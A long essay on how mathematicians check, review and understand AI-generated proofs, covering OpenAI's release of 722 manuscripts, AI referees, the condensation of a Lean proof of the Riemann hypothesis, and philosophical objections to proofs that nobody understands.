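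Reviewers also lose the author, and Friedman's dialogue between prover and sceptic needs a prover who can answer. At a seminar, the speaker has to answer a colleague's objection to the colleague's satisfaction. Referees raise their objections by letter. If Lemma 4 seems to fail in dimension two, the author can usually say within a day whether the lemma is wrong or the referee has missed an assumption. A reader can put the same question to a model, but the reply may be a new argument that doesn't explain the old one.

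All of this matters a great deal when hundreds of long proofs arrive on the same day, but not much when a proof is short and experts want to read it, as with the unit distance disproof.

### The 722 papers of October 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) appeared on 1 August. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, it is 249 pages long, with a Lean proof for each result and a stated computing cost of about $2,000 for all ten. Seven weeks later, a newer model had resolved more than 100 open problems. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI acknowledges that the pace surprised its own mathematicians and announces that an independent group based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton will advise it on reviewing and communicating such results.

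On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort per result as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which is a long way from the 10,000 agents of the Navier–Stokes search. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted what was in the release four days later:

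| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Open problems that the manuscripts address | 372 |
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems that OpenAI presents as fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Problems with special cases solved | another 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs repaired by 10 October | 14 |

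If a referee needed one 40-hour week for each manuscript, checking the whole set by hand would take almost 29,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. The load is also uneven. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, has 73 papers in theoretical computer science alone. They address 40 groups of problems, including some, like the Unique Games Conjecture, that specialists have worked on for decades. The list also repeats a warning from OpenAI's repository that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

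The warning was sound. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Buzzard notes in his Xena Project post that none of the three had Lean code. One would hope for this, but it is only weak evidence for the papers that do have code, because a single error led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the release had no Lean code.

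The way the error spread is more concerning than the error itself. One paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The paper's answer is no. As Leech and colleagues point out, its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody outside OpenAI had then confirmed. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%. Reviewers with limited time would therefore do well to start with the papers that others rely on, even if their theorems are less famous.

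So far the famous results have received most of the attention. A 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function and the Dirichlet *L*-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari discussed it on his blog within two days, and an outside programmer repeated the check of its Lean proof, whose statement is nine lines long. Nobody had expected such a result before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. In November Alpöge gave a second proof of the theorem, covering the same functions, but it does not verify the prose of the earlier paper.

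The status of the other papers is less clear. On 12 November Buzzard still put the number of retractions at three. He also wrote that nobody had yet run the tests he recommends for many of the papers with Lean code, although he had no reason to expect them to fail. Some of that code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. The latest figure for repairs is still 14, from 10 October. There seems to be no comparable count of papers that an outside expert has read in full and found correct.

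Without that count, nobody can work out an error rate. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs make 17 faulty proofs, or 2.4% of 722, but that is the true rate only if somebody read all 722 carefully. If experts read only 50 papers in those four days, about a third of the papers they read were faulty. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level, which is fair, since referees almost always ask for some in a long human-written paper.

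### Who answers for the text

The basic rules for journals and archives are older than these results. In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, decided that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. People who use one must disclose how they used it and are answerable for everything it wrote. Earlier that year arXiv, where most mathematicians post papers before a journal has accepted them, had adopted a similar position. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, partly because language models had made them quick to write. The change did not affect research papers, so a new theorem with a machine-written proof can still appear there as long as a person signs it.

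The Leiden Declaration of June 2026 does not bind any journal. OpenAI released its October papers outside the ordinary rules, in a repository on GitHub, a site programmers use to share code, and no editor or moderator screened them. OpenAI wrote its own protocols for revisions and citations, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations, and says it is looking at alternatives hosted by the mathematical community. The manuscripts name the company as their author, so a referee has no individual mathematician who vouches for a given proof. Friedman also objects that OpenAI treated problems as "solved" on the day the papers appeared, before anyone else could have checked them.

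Even where disclosure rules apply, a statement that the author used ChatGPT could describe a corrected comma or an entire proof, and it doesn't tell a reader how much a person has checked. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, an August 2026 paper by the statistician Tianle Liu, is more informative. Liu studies a version of a random process that the mathematician Mark Kac introduced in 1956 as a simple model of a gas. Each step rotates an object in *n*-dimensional space by a random angle in the plane spanned by two randomly chosen coordinate axes. The question is how many steps it takes for the object's orientation to become close to uniformly random.

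A reader can quickly check that at least $n(n-1)/2$ steps are necessary. Each step contributes one angle, and describing an orientation takes $n(n-1)/2$ angles (three in ordinary space). With fewer steps, the orientations that the object can reach have zero volume in the space of all orientations. Pillai and Smith had shown earlier in 2026 that about $n^2\log n$ steps are enough. Liu's paper presents a proof that a constant multiple of $n^2$ is enough. This half of the theorem takes more than 80 pages, with section headings such as "Root evacuation, deposits, and reflected Ricci coupons", and even a specialist would need a long time to read it.

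Liu reports that the proof came from about three days of directed work with OpenAI's Codex, followed by about a day of repairs and checking. Codex ran several agents in parallel, some of which looked for counterexamples to proposed lemmas, and it dropped some claims that turned out to be too strong. A collaborator then ran two further checks with Claude Opus 5. Liu personally reviewed the theorem, the cited sources, the overall structure and the main reductions. No person had yet finished a line-by-line check, so Liu calls the paper "a preliminary proof report". Liu takes responsibility for it and promises to record corrections and the progress of the checking in later versions.

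The statement is useful because it distinguishes kinds of evidence that the word "verified" alone would combine. Liu treats agreement among AI agents as a reason to check further, never as a proof. Another author might have reported the two Claude passes as independent verification. A list of the lemmas that nobody had read would make the statement more useful, since a volunteer would then know where to begin. The statement also relies on the author's honesty, and a careless author has a strong incentive to claim more checking than took place.

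The Acuavivas give a different status for their five results. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex agents produced the proofs, and people then checked them by ordinary mathematical reading, fixed minor mistakes and took responsibility for the final text. Nobody has formalised the proofs. The original machine output is on the project's website, so readers can see how much the editing changed. The Acuavivas chose Banach spaces because they could check the results. Each proof needed a reader who knew the definitions, the cited theorems and the literature in the area. Other mathematicians had proposed four of the five problems, so people were already waiting for the answers. Probably few of OpenAI's 372 problems had such well-prepared readers on the day of the release.

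### Reviewing in public

Volunteers might review proofs when no editor is going to assign referees. Marco Trombetti, a mathematician at the University of Naples, proposed a website for this two weeks before the October release. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes the site, which is meant to resemble a "Git Hub" of proofs. Someone posts an AI-generated argument, and others can point out a gap, suggest a correction, note that the result is already known, link it to the literature or certify that the proof appears to be right. As these contributions accumulate, the result would gain what Trombetti calls "collective mathematical confidence".

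A public record of reviews would have a clear advantage over a journal, where normally only the editor and the author see a referee's report. It would keep people from wasting time by separately finding the same gap in an unpublished proof. It could also show which problems people had already tried and failed to solve with AI, which would save computing time.

There is little evidence that the forum works, since the only use Trombetti reports is his own. He posted several AI-generated papers with claimed solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of open questions in group theory, and he says he has not checked every detail himself. He considers this "partly the point of the experiment". That is a fair way to start, but it tests only whether people will post proofs, which nobody doubted. Few group theorists have time to check such proofs, and a forum that makes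 it easier to post unchecked papers could easily add to their work.

Two efforts after the October release began by looking for readers. On 24 October four mathematicians announced a shared repository for improving OpenAI's papers, which they said could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite anyone from students to professors to take part, and ask willing reviewers to name the subjects they are competent in. That would at least match papers with suitable readers, though which papers get reviewed still depends on who volunteers.

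Two days later, OpenAI tried a more directed approach. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announces three new results, in harmonic analysis, computational complexity and quantum field theory, and describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Before the release, the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each of whom would organise a group to understand one of the results. The shepherds recommended a different way of releasing each one. Their role is closer to an editor's, and it means each result has someone to follow up with the reviewers. But finding shepherds for 372 problems, rather than three, would mean recruiting a large share of the leading experts in many fields.

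### AI systems as referees

One remedy for a shortage of human readers is to have AI systems do some of the reading. A model can read a 60-page proof in minutes, and do so twenty times without tiring, but it is less certain how well it judges what it reads. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a benchmark that includes unsolved problems, avoids relying on such judgements by choosing problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI explains that judging written proofs is laborious and error-prone even for people, and that AI judgements of advanced material are not yet reliable enough.

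Models are usually given a complete proof and asked whether it is correct. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, argues that this makes a model likely to accept a weak step when most of the proof looks plausible. Sun's system checks the proof one step at a time and must write out whatever the author left unstated. If it can't, it marks the step as suspect.

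Take the step "*p* divides *ab*, so *p* divides *a* or *b*". To fill it in, the checker must list three things. It needs the facts that the proof itself has established, called Γ, the outside theorems that the step relies on, called Σ, and the trivial rules of logic and algebra, called *T*. The step passes if its conclusion, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, follows:

$$\Gamma_i \cup \Sigma_i \vdash_{T_i} a_i$$

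Here Σ contains Euclid's lemma, which makes the step valid when *p* is prime, so Γ must contain the fact that *p* is prime. If the proof has shown only that *p* is odd, the step fails, because *p* could be 9, which divides 3 × 6 = 18 but neither 3 nor 6. A quick reader could easily miss this because mathematicians often use *p* for a prime.

Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when its written-out version is complete and each outside theorem has either a proof or a precise citation. It becomes "flawed" only when the checker can produce a specific error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. The checker then rechecks the error and reopens the step if the complaint was a quibble about wording. The checker can also split a step that covers too much. It accepts the proof once all the steps are verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or resumes work five times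 in a row without progress.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs, of which human experts judged 10 wrong and 11 right. Most relate to First Proof, a set of research questions whose authors had solved them but kept the answers off the internet until AI systems had tried them. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The step-by-step checker caught all 10, but failed to verify 3 of the 11 correct proofs. One of these treated a group as "linear", meaning that matrices can represent its elements. Specialists in that area take this for granted, but the proof never stated it and the general definition doesn't guarantee it, so the checker did not accept the assumption.

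These are encouraging numbers from a very small test. A checker that wrongly accepted a quarter of all flawed proofs would still catch all ten about once in 18 tries, and the advantage over ordinary reading is a difference of only two proofs. If the rates hold and an editor has 1,000 machine-written papers, 100 of them wrong, the checker would reject all 100 along with about 245 correct ones. A human expert would then have 345 papers to look at instead of 1,000, but more than two thirds of the rejected papers would be correct.

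OpenAI's experience with First Proof is the closest we have to a second comparison with experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten questions in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the work included exchanges between the internal model and ChatGPT, partly to verify the arguments. After experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct. It had earlier been confident of one that the experts judged wrong. We can't calculate the accuracy of ChatGPT's checks from these results, because several attempts were still under review and ChatGPT may not have checked them all. A second round of First Proof now provides material for a better test. Acuaviva and Acuaviva note that it put ten new questions to four AI systems, and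 that its organisers released the solutions together with the referee reports. Running several AI referees on those solutions, without showing them the reports, would give a comparison with experts on up to 40 proofs.

The main objection to AI referees is that the author and the referee may fail in the same places, and a larger sample wouldn't resolve it. Sun's two missed proofs, for example, looked rigorous but presented false mathematics in areas the model didn't know well. A model that is unfamiliar with an area is likely both to make that kind of error and to accept it.

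Selection makes this worse. Suppose a system produces 100 flawed proofs, checks them, and discards the 80 whose errors it can detect. A referee built on the same model then receives only the 20 whose errors that model has already missed. Its success rate on these could be far below 80%, even if it scores 80% on a benchmark of assorted errors. Using a fresh copy as the referee, as Danus does, helps with mistakes that come from following a long and misleading train of thought. But it does not supply knowledge that both copies lack, and it did not protect Danus from the wrong definition in a published paper.

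Using a different company's model, as Liu's collaborator did, should reduce the overlap, but it's unclear by how much, because the models learn from much of the same literature. Human referees also share assumptions with human authors, because they come from the same departments and read the same textbooks, and false theorems have survived peer review for years as a result. The objection justifies giving less weight to an AI referee's approval, but it doesn't show that an unread paper is better off without AI review.

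An AI referee's report of a specific error also deserves more trust than a report that it found none, because an expert can check the error directly. If a model flags the sign in equation 14 as wrong, an expert can confirm or reject that in minutes, whatever the model's weaknesses. A report of no errors gives the expert nothing specific to check. AI referees are therefore most useful for finding specific mistakes and for deciding which papers people should read first. Their approval alone is a weak basis for accepting a paper, since the evidence supports that judgement least.

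## From a correct proof to one people can understand

A kernel can accept a proof without anyone comparing it with earlier mathematics to find out what is new. So by 21 November 2026 mathematicians could be sure the Riemann hypothesis was true, but hardly any of them could say what the new mathematics was. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that week, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

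A condensed proof is a shorter version of a verified proof, rewritten so that people can follow or reuse it. It has to prove the same theorem, and it needs its own check because rewriting can introduce mistakes. The best example so far is the Riemann proof, whose code shrank from 17 million lines to about 113,000 within five days. By the end of the month there was a written proof of about 700 pages.

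### What Alpöge released

The four-page note that came with the Lean code describes the proof without giving it. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it would be inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read. He said the document was more than 250,000 pages long, and the figure soon spread through the press. On 23 November he admitted on X that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

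The code was no easier to read. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) estimates that reading all 17 million lines at the speed of ordinary prose would take more than 13 working years. Alpöge wrote of the code on X, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

### The idea he singled out

The Riemann hypothesis limits how much the count of primes can differ from its expected value. The proof uses a weighted count, in which a whole number has weight log *p* if it is a power of a prime *p*, and weight 0 otherwise. Up to 10, the numbers with nonzero weight are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and their weights add up to log 2,520, or about 7.83. Up to 100, the total is about 94.05. The total up to *x* is close to *x*, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the error grows at most slightly faster than $\sqrt{x}$.

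Stepanov studied a similar question about finite number systems. In a system with *q* numbers, an equation such as $y^2=x^3+1$ should have about *q* solutions, with an error of at most $2\sqrt{q}$. When *q* is 7, it has 11 solutions, so the error is 4, within the limit of about 5.3. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times at every solution. For example, $(x-1)^3$ vanishes three times at *x* = 1, because the polynomial and its first two derivatives are all zero there. A nonzero polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes *m* times at each of *N* solutions, *mN* is at most *D*.

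Suppose, to simplify, that the degree is (*m* + *c*)*q* for some constant *c*. Dividing by *m* gives

$$N \le q + \frac{cq}{m}$$

Increasing *m* reduces the error, which falls to $c\sqrt{q}$ at $m=\sqrt{q}$. In the full construction, another error term grows with *m*, so making *m* much larger than this doesn't help.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros, so the new proof uses its chain of theta lifts instead. Alpöge singled out Claude's suggestion to make the chain $\sqrt{X}$ long for a count of primes up to *X*.

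The mathematician Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows what the length does. Liu uses the chain to build a family of functions and studies a determinant that measures the volume they span. An upper bound on this determinant contains the error in the prime count *m* times, where *m* is the length of the chain. A lower bound comes from arithmetic, ultimately because a nonzero whole number can't be smaller than 1. Together they give

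$$D(A-3L) \le n(A-mR+L)+2DI$$

Here *R* is the error in the prime count, suitably rescaled, *D* is the dimension of the whole space, and *n* is the dimension of the part that the functions span. *A* is a large quantity common to both bounds, while *L* and *I* are smaller error terms. Because *n* is at most *D* and almost equal to it, the large terms cancel, which leaves roughly

$$mR \le 4L+2I$$

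After rescaling, Liu can keep the right-hand side below any fixed power of *x*, however small. Dividing by *m*, which is about $\sqrt{x}$, then shows that the error is at most about $1/\sqrt{x}$. Liu's count divides the weight of each number *n* by about *n*, so this corresponds to an error of about $\sqrt{x}$ in the ordinary count, as the hypothesis requires.

The inequality also explains why the length had to be $\sqrt{x}$. With a chain of length $x^{1/3}$ and equally small error terms, the argument would exclude only zeros with real part above 2/3. A chain much longer than $\sqrt{x}$ would exclude zeros with real part 1/2, and infinitely many of those are known to exist, so the error terms must get worse beyond that length. Alpöge asked what else the length could have been.

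### From 17 million lines to 113,000

Volunteers began to tidy the code almost immediately. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), which compares three versions of the proof, reports that about two hundred people contributed. By merging and deleting files, they reduced the number of files by 73% but the number of lines by only 16%.

The large reduction came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein puts its compact edition at about 76,000 lines and its readable edition at about 300,000. The Lean community then made a copy of the readable edition its main version.

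| Version | Files | Lines, including blanks and comments | Times shorter than the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 175,187 | 17,374,215 | 1 |
| Volunteers' version, 25 November | 47,885 | 14,583,569 | 1.2 |
| Community's copy of the readable edition, 26 November | 802 | 478,591 | 36 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 794 | 112,827 | 154 |

The figure for the compact edition comes from *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs. The reduction is even larger when only code is counted. The original has no comments, so removing its blank lines leaves 15.5 million lines of code, about 204 times as many as the 76,000 in the compact edition. At the reading speed Cutts assumed, the compact edition would take 24 working days to read.

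More than 99% of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had guessed. But deleting the parts that the theorems did not use would not have produced a short proof. Takamatsu and colleagues traced the five main theorems back through the volunteers' version and found that they depended on 97% of the lines in its definitions, lemmas and theorems, so deleting everything else would have saved less than 3%. The Riemann code was long because it proved the theorems in a very roundabout way. In the Danus run on matroids, by contrast, the same kind of tracing left only 21% of the facts.

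Sernau's version proves the theorems through mostly different intermediate steps. Of its 26,018 declarations, only 47 match one in the volunteers' version by name or wording, and nine of those are the five theorems and the definitions needed to state them. Even among the 5,507 declarations that at least 100 other files used in the volunteers' version, only 17 have a counterpart in Sernau's. The new proof is shorter because it has far fewer steps, since the average declaration is still about 13.5 lines long.

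These comparisons match text, so they would miss a lemma restated in different terms. Takamatsu and colleagues checked 40 of the 385 declarations that shared only a distinctive name with an older one. Two stated the same result as the older declaration in slightly different notation, 20 were related to it, and 18 were unrelated. The method therefore shows only that people can't trace the old mathematical ideas line by line from one version to the other, not how many of those ideas survive.

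### What a shorter proof reveals

Length is a poor measure of a proof's insight. For example, $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. One proof checks the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6. A better one factors the number as $(n-1)n(n+1)$, a product of three consecutive whole numbers, of which at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. In Lean, the shortest proof might be a single command that makes the computer check the six remainders; this is shorter than the factorisation proof but explains less.

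Sernau's two editions differ similarly, with the one meant for reading about four times as long as the compact one. So the compression ratio gives an upper limit on how much code the theorem needs, but it doesn't measure how much of the code is new mathematics or how easily someone could learn it.

The new version's organisation is more helpful because it separates a general library from the part specific to this proof. Takamatsu and colleagues counted 30,086 places where the specific part uses something from the library and none where the library uses the specific part. In the volunteers' version, all seven main divisions depended on one another. The longest chain of files, each building on the one before, also fell from 147 steps to 47. This should help human readers, who have fewer earlier results to keep in mind as they follow such a chain. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*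 (2026) found that AI proofs tend to reach further back for earlier results than human proofs do, averaging 111.2 on its measure compared with 86.3.

A reader looking for the contribution can therefore start with the 303 files in the specific part. In *This is normal bad work*, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Sernau's division partly does this, but it is the programmers' own way of arranging the code, so a routine lemma useful only for this proof would be in the same part as the central idea.

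Little is public about how the proof was condensed. The project's documentation, which Takamatsu and colleagues quote, doesn't say how the people and Claude divided the work or how many attempts they made. It says that the new version follows the original method, proves many steps by other arguments, and includes some rewritten background material from the original. It also says that "No mathematician has read it through".

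It matters how much of this Claude could have done alone, because AI systems seem to have little reason to write clearly. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay from September 2026, predicted that AI proofs would be unreadable, because training rewards proofs for passing a proof checker and not for being readable. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises a similar concern, citing Tao's observation that agents write much longer proofs than people do and rarely find readable rearrangements on their own. The condensation shows that a model can help produce a far shorter proof when people ask for one, but it isn't evidence that a model would do so unasked.

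Further deletion is unlikely to shorten the code much. On 27 November, 1,045 proposed changes to the community's version were waiting for a decision. Takamatsu and colleagues found 38 declarations that appeared to have no use. Contributors had already proposed deleting 11, and the names of the other 27 still occurred elsewhere in the source, so deleting them would usually break the code. Another large reduction would need new mathematics or another rewrite.

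### Writing the argument in words

Rubinstein had meanwhile started with a guide for readers trained in classical number theory. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It covers only the zeta function. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

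The guide is unfinished, but unlike the code, it gives readers thirteen definite statements to ask about instead of hundreds of thousands of lemmas. It also surveys the published results that the Lean proof uses. Those results are already known, so the new contribution must lie elsewhere. A gap in the guide means that part of the explanation is missing, but it does not make the theorem less certain, because Lean has already checked a complete proof.

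Liu's paper is more ambitious. It covers all Dirichlet *L*-functions, follows the arrangement of Sernau's readable edition, and gives a proof in ordinary mathematical language that relies only on published results and not on the Lean code. At about 700 pages, it is less than one eightieth the length of Alpöge's 60,000-page document. Codex and Claude helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking. Lean checked Sernau's code but not Liu's prose, so readers still have to check the written proof. Liu thanks one reader, Kaiwen Jin, for finding an error.

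The introduction is useful even to someone who reads nothing else. It divides the proof into six parts and explains how each contributes to the final inequality, so an expert in theta lifts knows to begin with Part III. It also lets readers test Alpöge's choice of highlight. The chain of length $\sqrt{x}$ is still in Liu's version, even though almost none of the original lemmas remained in Sernau's. On 29 November Liu and the company AxiomMath separately posted proofs for two large classes of number fields, and both used the strategy of studying a determinant built from theta lifts.

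By the standard used for the unit distance proof, this makes the chain a strong candidate for the decisive step. But the versions are not independent, because Liu followed Sernau, who followed Alpöge. An expert might still find a proof that avoids theta lifts. Alpöge also said there had been tens of such moments and that he was giving just one to impress his fellow mathematicians, so the others still have to be found.

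### The case against proofs nobody understands

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to treating the original release as a proof in the full sense. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it.
2. A proof can do this only if people can understand it and share its ideas.
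3. People cannot understand the Riemann proof.
4. The Riemann proof therefore lacks something that mathematicians need from a proof.

The second premise is the hardest to state precisely. If one person must be able to check the whole argument, the premise excludes some of the best-known theorems. Fukui points out that the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and that no referee ever read all of it. If mathematicians only need to be able to check the argument collectively, the classification satisfies the premise, and the Riemann proof could too once people have divided Liu's 700 pages among themselves.

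The first premise also allows more than De Toffoli and Duede want. Someone who runs a kernel at home has to rely on the software, but not on Alpöge's word. Cutts compares this kind of knowledge to natural science, where astronomers trust what they see through a telescope. The third premise was true on 20 November and has become less true with each new version.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They now attack OpenAI's October release on three grounds, which also apply to the Riemann proof.

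Someone has to decide what the formal statement should say, and may get it wrong. According to Euler's formula, for example, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is always 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. Mathematicians spent a century working out which solids the theorem applied to. The risk of such a mistake is serious when a theorem depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, but small for the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had stated and tested in Lean before the proof existed.

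If software checks the proof, something must check the software. DeMillo and Lipton say that a reader has to trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The model's reasoning doesn't belong on that list, because the kernel checks the proof the same way however the model found it. Readers do have to trust the rest, but that is no reason to prefer human checking, because human checkers need checking too. Fukui recounts that referees worked for years on a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could say only that they were "99% certain". A computer-checked proof later settled the matter.

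DeMillo and Lipton then suppose that the statement is right and the software flawless, and ask what use the proof is. They hold that a proof is valuable because people can apply its methods to other problems, which they can do only if they can read it. An unreadable proof therefore shows only whether the theorem has been verified, and is otherwise almost worthless.

This last argument deserves the most attention because it doesn't depend on doubts about Lean. Some mathematicians held the same view long before there was a case to apply it to. Cutts recalls Jordan Ellenberg saying a year earlier that he wouldn't regard a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof at all, and that "I just don't care that that exists", so Ellenberg can't have been looking for a reason to belittle Alpöge's result.

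### Using a theorem before understanding it

One reply is that even a single bit can be valuable. Many theorems begin "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds", and those that needed it only for Dirichlet *L*-functions now hold without the condition. One example is Gary Miller's test for prime numbers, from the 1970s. It checks a number *n* using a series of smaller numbers, called bases, each of which either shows that *n* is not prime or is inconclusive. If the hypothesis holds, any *n* that is not prime will fail for some base up to $2(\log n)^2$, which is about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. Passing for all of these bases now proves that the number is prime, where previously it was only strong evidence.

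DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this reply, saying that nobody systematically removes such conditions throughout mathematics and that the interesting conditional theorems were valid anyway. They are right that the practical gain can be small, because programmers have long used a version of Miller's test with random bases, and there are other ways to prove that a number is prime. Still, someone who wants to know whether the number is prime needs the conclusion, and until November they could not get it from the conditional theorem.

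### Whether understanding follows

Another reply is that mathematicians need understanding, but it doesn't have to come first. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. Three days after the Lean community certified the proof, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a public collaboration to understand it, with a readable proof as one of the goals.

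A correct proof can go a long time before anyone finds a version people can understand. Fukui notes that Appel and Haken used a computer to prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map. Other mathematicians found a simpler proof 21 years later, but it still needed a computer. Work on making the Riemann proof understandable has gone much faster, probably because far more people wanted to do it and because they had AI systems to help. A little-known theorem among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts might wait indefinitely for the same work. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson therefore argues that mathematicians should receive academic credit for a good "motivated explanation".

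The condensation is also hard to reconcile with the utility argument as DeMillo and Lipton state it. Within nine days, Liu and AxiomMath had applied the same strategy to other number fields, so the proof contained a method that others could use. DeMillo and Lipton allow that people might extract an insight from pages of machine output, criticise it and strip away the "mechanical bloat". Sernau, Rubinstein and Liu have begun to do this, so the original release looks more like raw material for a contribution than a dead end.

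It is still unclear whether people had to understand the method before it could spread. Fukui believes that methods spread only when people understand them, but AI systems helped at every stage here, and the published record doesn't show how much of the reasoning any person followed. If models can apply a method to new problems without anyone understanding it, unreadable proofs will be more useful than DeMillo and Lipton think, though they may still teach people nothing.

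A third reply is that the same systems can explain their proofs, as they did for Rubinstein and Liu. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) takes a strict view of such help, holding that a text written by AI is "essentially sterile" and that any contribution comes from the mathematicians who engage with it. A reviewer objected that a well-written AI proof must be worth more than the work of a genius who never shares it. The paper agrees, but only because the AI proof could stimulate other people. By that reasoning, a brilliant human paper that nobody reads has no value either, so the argument gives no special reason to dismiss machine proofs. It does explain why the mere existence of Liu's 700 pages can't settle the matter.

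DeMillo and Lipton suggest a practical test of an AI proof in which someone presents it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answers questions from the audience. For the Riemann proof, the speaker might have to say which error term can no longer be controlled when the chain is longer than $\sqrt{x}$, or whether the method would work for an *L*-function that Liu's paper doesn't cover. Checking the proof in Lean wouldn't answer either question, and a speaker who had only memorised the six-part outline would probably struggle with both.

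## Research that no proof checker can settle

Most research has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. People have to confirm a claim about a training method or an old document some other way, and how they confirm it affects what they need to find in the transcript.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks in eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it guarantees the claim is true, and if an agent would struggle to pass it without being right. Formal proof is at the top, followed by tests a computer can run, then physical experiments and simulators. Expert judgement comes sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work comes last. Most research agents work on the lower tiers.

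One project can contain claims that differ in how well they can be checked. When an agent chooses where to point a telescope, the next observation shows whether it chose well, but nothing checks what the agent then says about the spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim tends to make the others seem more credible. A reader should therefore split a result into separate claims before deciding which parts of the transcript to read.

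### Results that anyone can recompute

In October 2026 an internal Claude model solved an old puzzle in cryptography. Many systems sign data using elliptic curves that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2000. These curves have equations like $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, where *b* depends on a 160-bit number called the seed. The seed first goes through SHA-1, a function that scrambles its input, so nobody could choose a convenient *b* and work back to a seed. But somebody could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

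The best story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds actually came from `drand48`, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. The generator keeps a 48-bit number *X* and updates it at every step by the rule

$$X_{k+1} = (25214903917\,X_k + 11) \bmod 2^{48}$$

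The same starting value always gives the same sequence, so anyone can test the claim:

1. Start the generator from the claimed time, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.
2. Take one byte from each output. Every 20 bytes make a candidate seed.
3. Apply SHA-1, build the curve and check that it meets the standard's conditions. If it doesn't, go on to the next 20 bytes.
4. Compare the accepted seeds with the published ones.

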